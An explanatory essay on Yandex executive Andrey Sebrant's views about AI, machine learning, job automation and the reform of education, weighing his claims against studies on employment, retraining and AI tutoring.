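# Andrey Sebrant on how AI changes work, education and society

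## Who is Andrey Sebrant, and why does he think machines can do intellectual work?

Andrey Sebrant is a Russian physicist who became a marketing executive at Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine. He also explains artificial intelligence to the Russian public through lectures, interviews and his own podcast. He usually discusses the automation of intellectual work, which means using machines for tasks that need judgement, language or creativity, and how this affects jobs, universities and daily life.

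Sebrant first worked in laser research. Math-Net.Ru's *Sebrant, Andrei Yulianovich*, an entry in a database of Russian scientific papers, lists fourteen articles he co-wrote between 1980 and 1995, many about what happens when a powerful laser pulse strikes metal or gas. He holds the degree of Candidate of Physical and Mathematical Sciences, roughly equivalent to a Western doctorate. According to a conference biography, Webit's *Andrey Sebrant*, he ran marketing at GlasNet, one of Russia's first internet companies, and edited the Russian pages of the American portal About.com. He joined Yandex in 2004 and became its director of product marketing in 2008.

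His later titles vary. In March 2023 ITMO.NEWS, the news site of ITMO University in St Petersburg, called him director of marketing services. The University of Belgrade (2024), announcing a lecture he gave that October, listed him as Director of Strategic Marketing and a professor at the Higher School of Economics, a large university in Moscow. He may have changed marketing posts between the two, or the same title may have been translated differently.

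Sebrant started his podcast out of irritation with other people's. When ITMO.NEWS asked him in about 2021 why he had started it, he first said "Damned if I know", then explained that hosts kept inviting him onto their podcasts and boring him. They asked when robots would enslave humanity, or how Yandex's driverless cars would solve the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should hit. So he put a recorder and a couple of microphones in his backpack and began talking to people he found interesting, mostly without a plan. One guest was Dimitri Ozerkov, then head of contemporary art at the Hermitage museum. In another episode, Sebrant predicted that keyrings, among other things, would disappear within twenty years.

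Sebrant's employer, Yandex, sells the technology he talks about, which is relevant when he tells an audience that machines make good colleagues. Yandex has published an interview on its own site in which he describes the opportunities AI offers businesses. Its direct AI sales are still small. AK&M's *Revenue of Yandex B2B Tech according to IFRS in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 revenue of Yandex AI Studio, the company's platform for AI products, at 2 billion roubles, almost double the year before. That was about 0.14% of the whole company's revenue, which was 1,441.1 billion roubles according to Yandex's *Яндекс объявляет финансовые результаты за IV квартал 2025 года и 2025 год* (2026). The share understates the company's stake in AI, since Yandex also uses it in its search engine, online marketplace and voice assistant, Alice. Yandex also builds its own large models. CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил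 мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026) covers the latest, an experimental language model released in September 2026.

Sebrant's statements on these subjects date from about 2017 to 2024, and he may have changed his mind since. He discussed them most fully in a lecture in about 2017, but ITMO.NEWS largely paraphrased it, so the wording is often not his. He also moderated a meetup on ChatGPT at ITMO in March 2023, but most of the forecasts there came from Alexander Krainov, who led AI development at Yandex, not from Sebrant.

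### Skill without the grammar book

Sebrant's arguments about work and education rest on a premise he set out in the 2017 lecture, that computers can do more than follow instructions spelled out by a programmer. People learned at school that a human decides what needs doing and writes it down as a sequence of commands, which the machine carries out. If computers could work only this way, much intellectual work would be safe from automation, because nobody can spell out how to write a good line of verse or recognise a face.

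Against this he sets the way children pick up a language. They play with other children, read graffiti, listen to cartoons, and slowly begin to speak. Nobody has taught them tenses or conjugations, and they can't explain the grammar they use. Machines, he argues, can acquire skills in the same way, and people resist the idea mainly because they believe theory has to come before practice. (He thinks this belief spoils the teaching of adults too.)

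The approach is called machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. One of Sebrant's everyday examples is card payments. He told the audience that a whole set of self-learning systems runs in the moment before "payment approved" appears. One of them might look for fraud. Without machine learning, a programmer would write a rule for this, such as blocking any large payment made abroad at night. Thieves would soon learn to keep their payments small, and honest travellers would find their cards blocked.

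With machine learning, engineers start instead from a large file of past payments, each marked as honest or fraudulent. They feed these to a neural network, a system of many simple connected units in which every connection has an adjustable strength. At first the strengths are random, and so are the network's answers. After each answer, a training program compares it with the correct one, works out whether a slightly higher or lower strength for each connection would have made the error smaller, and adjusts the strengths a little in that direction. After millions of such corrections, the engineers try the network on payments that were not in the file. If it does well on those too, it has picked up a general pattern and hasn't merely memorised the old cases. No engineer wrote that pattern, which exists only as a very long list of connection strengths.

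A network learns more like a child when it trains on text, because the examples contain their own answers. The developer hides the next word of a sentence, has the network predict it, and adjusts the connection strengths using the actual word. Most of the training behind ChatGPT works this way. ChatGPT runs on a generative model, a neural network that produces text, images, music or code.

The inability to explain also carries over to machines. In an interview from early 2018, Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS that Yandex's search engine turned the meaning of each request into a 300-dimensional vector. This is a position fixed by 300 numbers, just as two numbers fix a point on a map, and requests with similar meanings are close together. None of the 300 directions has a name in any human language. He said it would take people perhaps a year to work out why one request produced one result, but no one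 can picture the space.

The comparison fails in several ways, most of all in the amount of material. On generous estimates, a child has heard about a hundred million words by the early teens. Developers train large language models on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. Children get far more out of each sentence, and they learn to talk with hardly any record of failures. Sebrant did not put it that way, but in the 2018 interview he called the need for large amounts of data an objective limit of the technology. He gave the example of a medical system that learns from heart recordings. It needs the cardiogram, treatment and long-term outcome for a great many patients, including those who got worse. Collecting such records can take years, and at the time most cardiograms were still on paper.

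Children also learn language by using it. They ask for a ball, for example, and either get it or don't. A network trained only on text lacks that experience. How much this matters is a long-standing dispute, and Sebrant's remarks don't settle it. But Alice did, like a child, pick up the habits of the people it learned from. It learned from hundreds of thousands of conversations between internet users, and Yandex then got complaints that it was insolent. Sebrant said this was how people talk online.

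The child comparison refutes the objection that a system can't have a skill unless someone can state its rules, since every four-year-old is a counterexample. It doesn't show that examples are enough for every skill, or that a machine learns the same thing a child does. Sebrant has little patience with doubts about the second point. In 2017 he complained that discussions of it usually end with someone pointing out that humans have souls and prefrontal cortexes while machines have only silicon, which he regards as old-fashioned anthropocentrism. That is probably a fair description of many such discussions, but a critic could grant that silicon is no obstacle and still ask what a particular system has learned.

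### The moving line

In the same lecture, Sebrant said that throughout history machines have kept taking over activities that people had thought only humans could do. He gave three recent examples. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The same year, two Yandex analysts, Ivan Yamshchikov and Alexei Tikhonov, came up with an album with lyrics by a neural network that could imitate a chosen songwriter. The album, *404*, came out under the band name Neyronnaya Oborona ("Neural Defence"), a play on the Siberian punk group Grazhdanskaya Oborona ("Civil Defence"). In 2017 a Yandex network produced a melody in the style of the composer Alexander Scriabin.

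Three cases from two years are too few to support a claim about all of history, and two of them were his own company's projects. Still, the general direction is hard to dispute, and events since 2017 have supported him. By October 2024, he had extended the point to robots in the abstract of his Belgrade lecture. He described AI as moving into a variety of robots and called "artificial general robotics" as exciting a goal as artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. The picture of a moving line between human and machine work omits the possibility that the human side can grow. Sebrant himself expects new occupations to appear there, so people need not have less to do even if machines steadily take over existing work.

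Sebrant said that with this music Yandex had given "direct proof" that machines are "our equal partners in regard to intellectual activity", companions rather than rivals. He argued that people can't take in all the data that now surrounds them, while machines can, so the film image of a human master and a mechanical servant no longer fits.

This seems to confuse imitating a style with being a partner, who normally has some say in what the pair are making. For *404*, two people had the idea and chose a songwriter's manner for the network to imitate, and the network supplied words in that manner. Similarly, someone chose Scriabin as the model for the melody, and success meant sounding like him. Good imitation is a real achievement, but neither case could have shown more than that. The argument from data doesn't establish equality either, since a crane lifts what its operator can't and nobody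 calls it the operator's equal. Sebrant could correctly reply that cranes don't write lyrics, but his argument would then rest on the lyrics, which in 2017 were pastiche.

Go is much better evidence of intellectual ability, because the rules decide who has won, whatever the style of play. AlphaGo's developers trained it first on records of human games and then by having it play against itself. It became stronger than the people whose games it had started from, which a program can't do by imitation alone. But Lee Sedol played against AlphaGo as an opponent, so Go is the weakest example for calling a machine a "partner", even though it is the strongest for calling one an "equal" (or, if anything, "superior").

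More recent evidence points the same way as Go. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI models had reached 94% by September 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of original and very hard mathematics problems, where reproducing somebody's style doesn't help. Sebrant was right that machines can do intellectual work, and he saw it earlier than many. Whether people and machines are partners depends on who sets the goals and who can overrule whom, which test scores don't measure. His own advice in the 2017 lecture gives people the role of a manager, since he said they should have the courage to delegate tasks to machines and the wisdom to know which ones.

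### Do insiders see further?

Sebrant also used Go to argue that people who work at technology companies predict the future better than outsiders do. He said insiders know which projects are under way at their own firm and its competitors, and have a good idea of how those projects will turn out. In his view, scholars in the humanities tend to be sceptical, partly because they can't imagine a machine taking part in intellectual activity. As evidence, he cited journalists at *Wired* and the *Wall Street Journal* who predicted in 2014 that machines would need at least another ten years to win at Go, when they needed only two.

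The case fits Sebrant's claim less well than it appears to. The ten-year figure in Alan Levinovitz's *Wired* article came from an insider, Rémi Coulom, who had programmed one of the strongest Go programs of the day but couldn't see the work at DeepMind. This suggests a narrower version of the claim, in which the advantage belongs to people who can see the particular project rather than to everyone in the industry.

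Todd's article offers a broader test. He scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had himself predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year.

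Sebrant would have expected roughly this ranking, in which people closer to the work made better forecasts. It is less clear that they did better because they knew more. Company leaders have something to sell and tend to forecast fast progress in any year, so they would score well in a period of fast progress even without inside information. Only a period in which the technology disappointed could show whether knowledge or optimism explains their accuracy. Their forecasts were also slightly too high, as their interests would lead one to expect.

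Another difference is that Todd measured test scores and revenue, which are closely tied to projects that insiders can see, while Sebrant's lecture was about forecasts of how society and everyday life will change. Knowing what a laboratory will release next year may not help much with those forecasts. Sebrant seems to have come to a similar view. In the interview of about 2021, he said of the society now taking shape that "we don't know what will happen next", and added that no thinker of the feudal age could have described developed capitalism.

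An insider ought to do well at short-range forecasts like those Sebrant made in 2018. He said Alice could not return to a topic from ten or so exchanges earlier. A user who asked it to find her husband, chatted about fishing and then came back to the husband would get an arbitrary answer. He thought fixing this would take years because there wasn't enough computing power. He also saw no way of building a separate Alice for each of 50 million users within two years. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could use earlier replies throughout a long conversation. His forecast of "years" was correct, but so vague that it could hardly have been wrong.

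## Which jobs does he expect machines to take, and which to stay with people?

In his lecture of about 2017, Sebrant predicted that machines would replace people in tasks that need no creativity. For tasks that need a good deal of it, he expected algorithms to work alongside the musician or artist. He made two exceptions, expecting people to keep work that depends on emotion, such as that of psychologists and nannies, and occupations that don't exist yet, because machines have to learn from someone.

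In the same lecture, ITMO.NEWS reported, he said that algorithms were slowly becoming able to do activities that require intuition or creativity, so the rule doesn't depend on machines being uncreative. Probably the best reason to think a machine that can write lyrics would still only help the lyricist is that somebody has to decide what is worth writing. That would keep a person in the process, though perhaps fewer people than before.

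Sebrant's rule doesn't account for demand. Suppose ten designers each make ten posters a week, and a generative model lets each of them make twenty. If clients still want a hundred posters, five designers can do the work and the other five lose their jobs, even though everyone left is cooperating with a machine. If posters become so cheap that clients order three hundred, the studio needs fifteen designers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payrolls, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how strongly demand responds.

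Design is an awkward case for him. In Russia, a study by the Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow, found that AI and older kinds of automation are both putting pressure on about 50 professions, including translators, journalists, designers, application programmers and marketers like Sebrant.

Sebrant's rule implies that most of these people should be working with machines rather than losing out to them. The study assessed pressure on their professions, not job losses, so it doesn't show that AI has eliminated their jobs.

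Sebrant could reply that much of a designer's day goes on uncreative tasks, such as resizing one banner for twelve websites, and that machines are taking those. This is a fair reading of a rule about tasks, but it makes the rule hard to test, because people can always decide afterwards that the lost work wasn't creative. Repetition is easier to recognise in advance. www1.ru's *AI Impact on Employment in Russia* (2026) reports that experts surveyed by the newspaper *Vedomosti* expected no mass layoffs in Russia, only local cuts in repetitive work such as data processing, report preparation, basic programming and standard communications.

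### From the call centre to the drone

Sebrant's fullest example of a job that machines will take is the call-centre operator. In the early-2018 interview, ITMO.NEWS cited a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that up to 800 million people might lose their jobs by 2030, and asked him how anyone could motivate them to retrain. He answered that many organisations, including Yandex, had long since begun replacing operators with robots. The mobile network MegaFon had one called Elena that ran on Yandex technology, though many callers still asked it for a human. He didn't think losing the job was much to regret, since he had never met anyone who had dreamed of it as a child. He said operators might fly drones instead, which could be far more exciting and required no special skills, only a couple of months' retraining.

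He meant this as an illustration, but it leaves out how many new jobs there would be, where they would be and how well they would pay, all of which would matter to a sacked operator. The number of new jobs doesn't depend on the number lost, because a company needs operators in proportion to its calls and drone pilots in proportion to the fields it sprays or the pipelines it inspects. The new jobs may also be somewhere else, since people can answer a phone from almost any town, while someone usually has to take the drone to the field. And if almost anyone can learn the work in two months, employers will have plenty of candidates and little reason to pay well.

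Retraining seems to raise earnings, though unevenly. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Benjamin Hyman, Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million spells of training in American public job programmes between 2012 and 2023. They compared the earnings of people who trained with those of similar people who received only help with their job search. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained substantially from training, though about 25% less than other trainees. Those who trained for jobs that were themselves AI-intensive gained 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training. This supports Sebrant's view that people can move to other work, but most of these trainees had lost their jobs before ChatGPT existed, so they weren't competing with many others displaced by the same technology.

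A chart from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, shows that employment among the youngest American customer-service representatives has fallen since the launch of ChatGPT, while employment among older ones has stayed fairly stable or kept growing. If a robot could do the whole job, one would expect older operators to lose their jobs too, at least eventually.

One reason they haven't may be that operators can work with machines too. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant, some earlier than others. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, which the agent could use or ignore. Across 5,172 agents, it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the best became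 slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the strongest agents, and beginners seem to have picked up their habits from it.

So people and machines can cooperate in a job that Sebrant gave as an example of replacement. Jobs could still be lost, though. If each agent solves 15% more problems an hour and customers bring no more problems than before, the company needs about 13% fewer hours of work. The study measured output rather than staffing, so it doesn't show whether the company cut those hours.

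### How safe are the two exceptions?

Sebrant's argument that new occupations are safe from automation suited the machine learning of 2017, when engineers usually trained a separate network for each task and needed many examples of people doing it. A general model can now attempt a task that nobody has shown it by drawing on related material or following written instructions. New occupations also produce the examples that machines need, so they are protected only until enough people have done the job. Whenever someone flies a drone, for example, its software can record the camera picture and every movement of the controls, which is the data an engineer would want for training an automatic pilot.

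ITMO.NEWS, in its account of the March 2023 meetup, gave prompt engineers, who specialise in phrasing requests so that a model produces the desired result, as an example of the new jobs AI had created. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the job was already becoming obsolete, partly because models had got better at interpreting what people meant.

Companies still pay people to teach machines. Anastasia Cherkesova reports in *Яндекс привлечёт до 1000 специалистов по обучению ИИ* that Yandex plans to recruit up to 1,000 specialists by the end of 2026 to teach its AI about finance, medicine and engineering. This is roughly the kind of new work Sebrant expected. But if the teaching succeeds, Yandex's AI will be able to do more of what financiers, doctors and engineers do now.

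His exception for emotional work covers nannies and psychologists, whose jobs are rather different. A nanny has to lift, feed and chase a child, and parents have to trust whoever does it, so the job would be hard to automate even if machines understood feelings. A psychologist mostly talks, which language models can also do. Employment figures for care work are therefore weak evidence that emotional work protects a job. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, Thompson describes an earlier version of the payroll study, from August 2025, which found steady or rising employment in jobs less exposed to AI, such as home health aides. Aides also help people wash and get out of bed, and this physical work may protect their jobs more than the emotional work does.

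Sebrant's own example of a replaceable job is the call-centre operator, which fits his creativity rule. But operators spend much of their time calming angry people, so the emotional exception would keep the job with humans. He didn't say which should win when the two conflict.

### Fewer beginners

The broadest evidence on jobs is about people at the start of their careers, whom Sebrant's rule doesn't mention. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records from ADP, an American company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models and divided them into five groups.

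They found no mass loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, average employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment was therefore 19% lower in the exposed groups than in the others, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

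The paper also comes close to testing "cooperation or replacement" directly. The economists used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over from those where they mostly use the model as an aid. The declines were concentrated in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Sebrant was right that the distinction matters, but creativity may be the wrong way to decide which jobs fall on which side.

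*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the economists' findings, suggests another dividing line, between codified and tacit knowledge. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach. It has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, mentoring and repeatedly meeting real situations. This line can divide workers within the same occupation. A new graduate in law or programming has learned mostly codified knowledge, which language models have also learned, while a colleague with fifteen years' experience knows much that nobody has written down.

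The economists don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for remote work and rising interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI probably explains part of the gap, but how much is unknown.

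France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a study published by the Banque de France in October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist with. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office occupations, and links how easily a job can be automated to how much of it people can do from home.

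These are contracts that firms didn't sign, not jobs that disappeared. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending as well, and that firms reporting intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from others in total employment. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer posts to fill, so some of the missing hires may reflect workers staying in their jobs rather than machines replacing them.

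### Managers and teammates

Sebrant himself named a different group, minor, ineffective managers who only know how to monitor other people's work. In ITMO.NEWS's *On podcasts and "progressorship"* (about 2021), the interviewer recalled a podcast episode in which Sebrant had argued that technology would help get rid of them. The interviewer, a historian, objected that supervisors had survived every technological revolution since the wheel. Sebrant replied that society always changes and never rolls back, which doesn't explain why supervisors would disappear this time.

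He had given a better argument in 2018, when he said that algorithms could now make some of a company's important decisions. He described a boss who is shown a machine-learning system that works well and then insists that it choose only from decisions he has personally approved. Sebrant thought this defeated the purpose of building it. If the boss let the system decide, anyone employed mainly to approve decisions would have little left to do. But a company still needs someone to notice the system's mistakes and answer for the results, and a system that makes more decisions may need more checking. The American payroll figures don't separate managers from other workers, but they show no obvious sign of large job cuts. Employment grew in every age group over 25, and by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

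Sebrant described the threat differently at the ChatGPT meetup in March 2023. He said that every high-tech company he visited still employed people, and that when some of them were replaced, it was "not by robots, but by their own teammates" who had grasped new technology a little faster.

This mostly restates the part of his earlier rule about cooperation. If people and machines do creative work together, those who work better with machines will have an advantage. It leaves out the other part of the rule, in which the machine replaces the person, and as a general statement it would contradict what he said in 2018 about robots taking over from operators at Yandex. It also understates the machine's role. If one employee with a chatbot can do the work of two, the second loses the job to a colleague, but the company needs the chatbot to manage with one employee.

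The quick learner's advantage may be real but brief. At a seminar of HSE University, the Higher School of Economics where Sebrant teaches, Andrei Ternikov presented research showing that demand for AI skills had risen strongly, but the extra pay for having them fell by 20 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, most likely because more people acquired them. He found no empirical evidence that AI was substituting for workers. In the call-centre study, the assistant also narrowed the differences between teammates by helping the weaker agents most.

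If quicker employees were replacing slower ones on a large scale, more people should be leaving their jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and in France departures fell. Sebrant's remark may still describe the technology companies he visits, but it doesn't explain why applicants who have never worked on a team are finding it harder to get a first job.

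## What does he think people should learn, and how should universities change?

In the lecture of about 2017, Sebrant gave his audience four rules for "survival". They should be ready to learn and relearn all their lives, excel in teams of creative people and creative machines, know how to teach algorithms as well as people, and have the courage to delegate tasks to machines and the wisdom to pick the right ones.

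The first rule rests on his prediction that many occupations will last less than a human lifetime. According to ITMO.NEWS, he said that drone operators hadn't existed ten years earlier. He expected sales of petrol and diesel cars in Europe to end between 2025 and 2050, yet students were still writing papers on engine design. He also warned people in quieter industries not to think they could "dwell until retirement without learning new things".

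His advice may have been poor for a student in 2017 even if he is right about engines. The European Union later decided to end sales of new combustion cars from the start of 2035, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed letting carmakers sell some after that. A young engineer would have had most of two decades in which companies still sold engines, and a mechanic would have had longer. A declining occupation can also pay well for a time if people leave it faster than the work disappears.

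### One translator, four rules

Suppose a company that makes hospital equipment gives its translator a language model. She used to spend most of her day on first drafts, which the model now produces in seconds. Under the first rule, she learns to find mistakes in text that reads smoothly, and perhaps also what regulators require of a manual. In a few years she may have to learn something else.

Under the second rule, she works in a team with the model and an engineer who knows the equipment. When the model gives one valve two names, she notices and the engineer knows which is correct.

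To follow the third, she collects a few hundred sentences from old manuals with their approved translations, adds a list of technical terms, and gives them to the model as a guide. She keeps one manual back and tests the model on it to see whether the examples helped. In 2017 she would probably have needed a programmer for this, but now she can do most of it in ordinary language. Universities are turning this skill into coursework. In October 2026, CNews reported that HSE University and the Russian platform Nodul would write a standard for teaching people to work with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

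The fourth rule requires some arithmetic. Say the company's catalogue has 500 short product descriptions, which would take her 60 hours to translate. Checking the model's translations would take 15 hours, and a clumsy phrase does little harm, so she should delegate the descriptions. The 20 safety warnings would take her four hours to translate. Delegating them would save her perhaps half an hour, because she would have to compare every number and every "not" with the original, and a mistake she missed could injure a patient.

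The model will make mistakes in the catalogue, but she would too, and the sensible comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the work. In the 2018 interview, Sebrant described a conversation with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel prize in economics. Kahneman thought that the people who protest most against machines making important decisions treat the machines as gods, because they expect perfect accuracy.

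This translator can divide up the work because she has done it herself for years and knows where translations go wrong. A beginner who had delegated everything from the first day wouldn't know this. In his fourth rule, Sebrant asks for wisdom but doesn't explain how a beginner would get it.

### Programmers who play the guitar

When ITMO.NEWS asked him in early 2018 what future programmers should learn, Sebrant cited a book that Microsoft had released about a month before. He didn't name it, but it was probably *The Future Computed*. By his account, companies would increasingly look for people with a second specialty unrelated to their main one, such as a programmer who had also studied art history. Likewise, a personnel manager who takes some computer science won't become a first-class programmer, but will know how to work in the field.

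*The Future Computed* argues that engineers need more of the liberal arts and liberal-arts graduates need more engineering, but its emphasis differs from Sebrant's. It values languages, history and philosophy largely because they teach the critical and ethical thinking that people need to develop and manage AI. Sebrant stressed unconventional thinking and, above all, getting on with colleagues. He said a team will ask to get rid of a brilliant programmer nobody can bear to talk to, and that people prefer a good programmer who also plays the guitar to one who only programs.

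The guitar example is a reason to have a hobby, but it doesn't show that a course in art history makes anyone easier to work with. To improve graduates' soft skills, such as communication and teamwork, a university could teach them directly, for instance by marking group projects partly on how well the group worked together.

Other research supports his conclusion better than the evidence he gave. Andrew Hanks and colleagues (2024), in *Do Double Majors Face Less Risk?*, found that graduates with two main subjects had about 56% protection against shocks to earnings in the American labour market, compared with graduates who had one. The protection was greater when the two subjects were further apart, as Sebrant would have predicted. This may be because such graduates have a second kind of job to turn to, rather than because they think more originally. People who choose two subjects may also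 be more adaptable to begin with.

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, David Deming (2017) found that the share of American jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012. Pay grew most in jobs that required both mathematics and social skills, a combination close to that of Sebrant's ideal programmer. But these figures end a decade before ChatGPT, and AI could have changed the pattern in either direction.

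Sebrant also blamed parents. He said psychologists from the Higher School of Economics and some experienced teachers had agreed, in conversations with him, that the fundamental problem is that most parents want their children to become improved copies of themselves. The parents mean well and want their children to get what they missed and avoid their mistakes, but the children will live in a different world, where the old ambitions may not be worth achieving.

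A conversation among colleagues is weak evidence for a claim about most parents. Sebrant's advice to learn an unrelated second specialty is also a little awkward coming from a physicist who went into marketing. It could still be right, but older people in any profession tend to recommend what worked for them.

### Does theory have to come first?

In an interview from about 2021, Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS that engineering education troubled him because it assumes that people learn what is in the textbooks and then make similar things for the rest of their lives. He thought this didn't fit even the present, let alone the future. IT students were better off because they could get real work experience while still at university or even school, whereas many engineers first encountered large factory machinery after they graduated.

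He had already gone further in criticizing language classes in 2017. He said that teachers pester adults with grammar because people are convinced that theory must come before practice. He disagreed, since children learn to speak without theory.

Decades of research on this question mostly go against him. *Effectiveness of L2 Instruction*, by John Norris and Lourdes Ortega (2000), combined the results of 49 studies of second-language teaching. Learners gained more when teachers explained a rule or directed attention to it than when they left learners to absorb it from examples. Jaemyung Goo and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a 2015 update. In Sebrant's favour, many of the tests used tasks such as filling gaps in sentences, where knowing a rule helps more than it does in conversation.

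Time probably explains much of the result. A child hears a language all day for years, while an adult in an evening class might get three hours a week, or 120 hours in a forty-week course. A two-minute explanation of the past tense can replace many examples. The teacher can give that explanation after the class has struggled through a conversation, which would address most of Sebrant's complaint and still give adults the rule.

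Rapid change may be a reason to teach engineers more theory. A student who learns a programming tool that companies drop three years later has to start again, but the mathematics underneath will still be useful. ITMO seems to have drawn this conclusion. Alexander Mayatin, who runs its programming faculty, said in 2025 that students must understand how technologies work as well as how to apply particular tools, ITMO.NEWS reported. In October 2026, ITMO News summarised a teaching conference at which experts expected fundamental mathematics and the ability to ask questions and set goals to matter more, and facts that AI can supply in one click to matter less.

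### When students delegate the exercise

Sebrant's advice to delegate is meant for work, where the result is what matters. Students write essays and solve equations only to learn how, and the results have no value to anyone else. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested what happens when AI helps with such work.

Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part during mathematics lessons. After a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised with only their notes and textbook, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that had hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away the answer. They then sat an exam without help. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower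 than those who had practised without AI, but didn't realise that they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the pupils without AI.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Greg Kestin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from Harvard, where 194 physics students studied one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run class with discussion and group exercises. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and usually in less time. The researchers had written the solutions in advance and set up the tutor to take students through them one step at a time. They tested the students straight after each lesson, so the experiment didn't measure how much they remembered later.

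In both experiments, the designers of the successful tutors had made it harder for students to avoid thinking for themselves. This fits the translator's case, since a trainee who lets the model translate every manual will produce good manuals but may never learn to recognise a bad one. Some Russian employers already seem to have this problem. According to ITMO News, Ilya Obabkov, acting rector of Ural Federal University, said at a 2025 conference that companies have to pay for extra training for newcomers who rely heavily on AI when developing products.

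Russian universities are nevertheless teaching students to use AI in assessed work. MSUPE, a Moscow university of psychology and education, joined a project with Yandex and HSE University that teaches students to use AI at every stage of writing a final thesis (MSUPE, 2026). Examiners then need to know how much of the thesis is the student's own work. CNews reported in December 2026 that HSE University and Yandex plan an experiment for the first half of 2027, in which they will draw up criteria for identifying a student's contribution to work done with AI and test whether the criteria are effective.

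### Will universities change before they lose students?

Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS in about 2021 that a university does not need to change as long as it is economically sound. He said global change would come only when other kinds of training began "intercepting" its potential students. When the interviewer objected that several universities, including ITMO and the Higher School of Economics, were already changing, Sebrant replied that they were changing the content.

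He considered "startup as a thesis" among the most important of these changes. Under this scheme, a university can accept a student's working business project in place of the usual dissertation, because the student has already shown they can solve practical problems. But he thought the scheme gives the university no way to assess the student in particular subjects or give credit for them. For example, a student who builds a successful delivery app has probably learned a good deal about databases but may know no statistics, and examiners can't tell from the app alone which courses to waive.

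In the same interview, he complained that most startups had become financial projects, many created only to return money to investors, and said that a startup makes no sense if it solves no problem for its users. Examiners who treated money raised as proof of success could therefore pass the kind of startup he disliked.

ITMO and the Higher School of Economics (HSE) have both changed a lot since 2025. HSE University (2025) reported that in June 2025 its rector, Nikita Anisimov, called AI training a basic requirement and said that first-year students who fail a digital literacy exam are expelled. A year later he told the Russian news service Vesti that from the new academic year HSE would teach students to use AI in their own professions. Students may use AI in their studies, but HSE expels those who lie about using it. In November 2026, CNews reported that HSE had deployed its own neural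 network as part of a new educational model.

ITMO has gone further in changing how it organises a degree. Its new model starts from the roles a graduate might fill rather than from one job title. It divides information technology into four domains, such as data and software engineering, and breaks these into roles, the competencies each role requires, and levels of skill. Students can build their own route and change it as they go. The university has also taught the approach to lecturers from elsewhere, who designed 54 course modules. Alexandra Klimova, who heads ITMO's centre for AI teaching methods, made a point very close to Sebrant's first rule when she told ITMO.NEWS that someone on an AI project may be a machine-learning engineer today and a data architect tomorrow.

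ITMO did this without running short of students. It had over 18,500 in 2025 and expected 6,800 more that academic year. The most obvious rival to a Russian computer science degree is Yandex's School of Data Analysis, which CNews reported had produced a record 390 graduates in 2026. That is far fewer than ITMO's intake, and many of the school's students also attend university. Companies have mostly worked with universities. Yandex, Sberbank and Alfa-Bank all have joint programmes with ITMO, and one of Yandex's, in AI for robots, charges no tuition.

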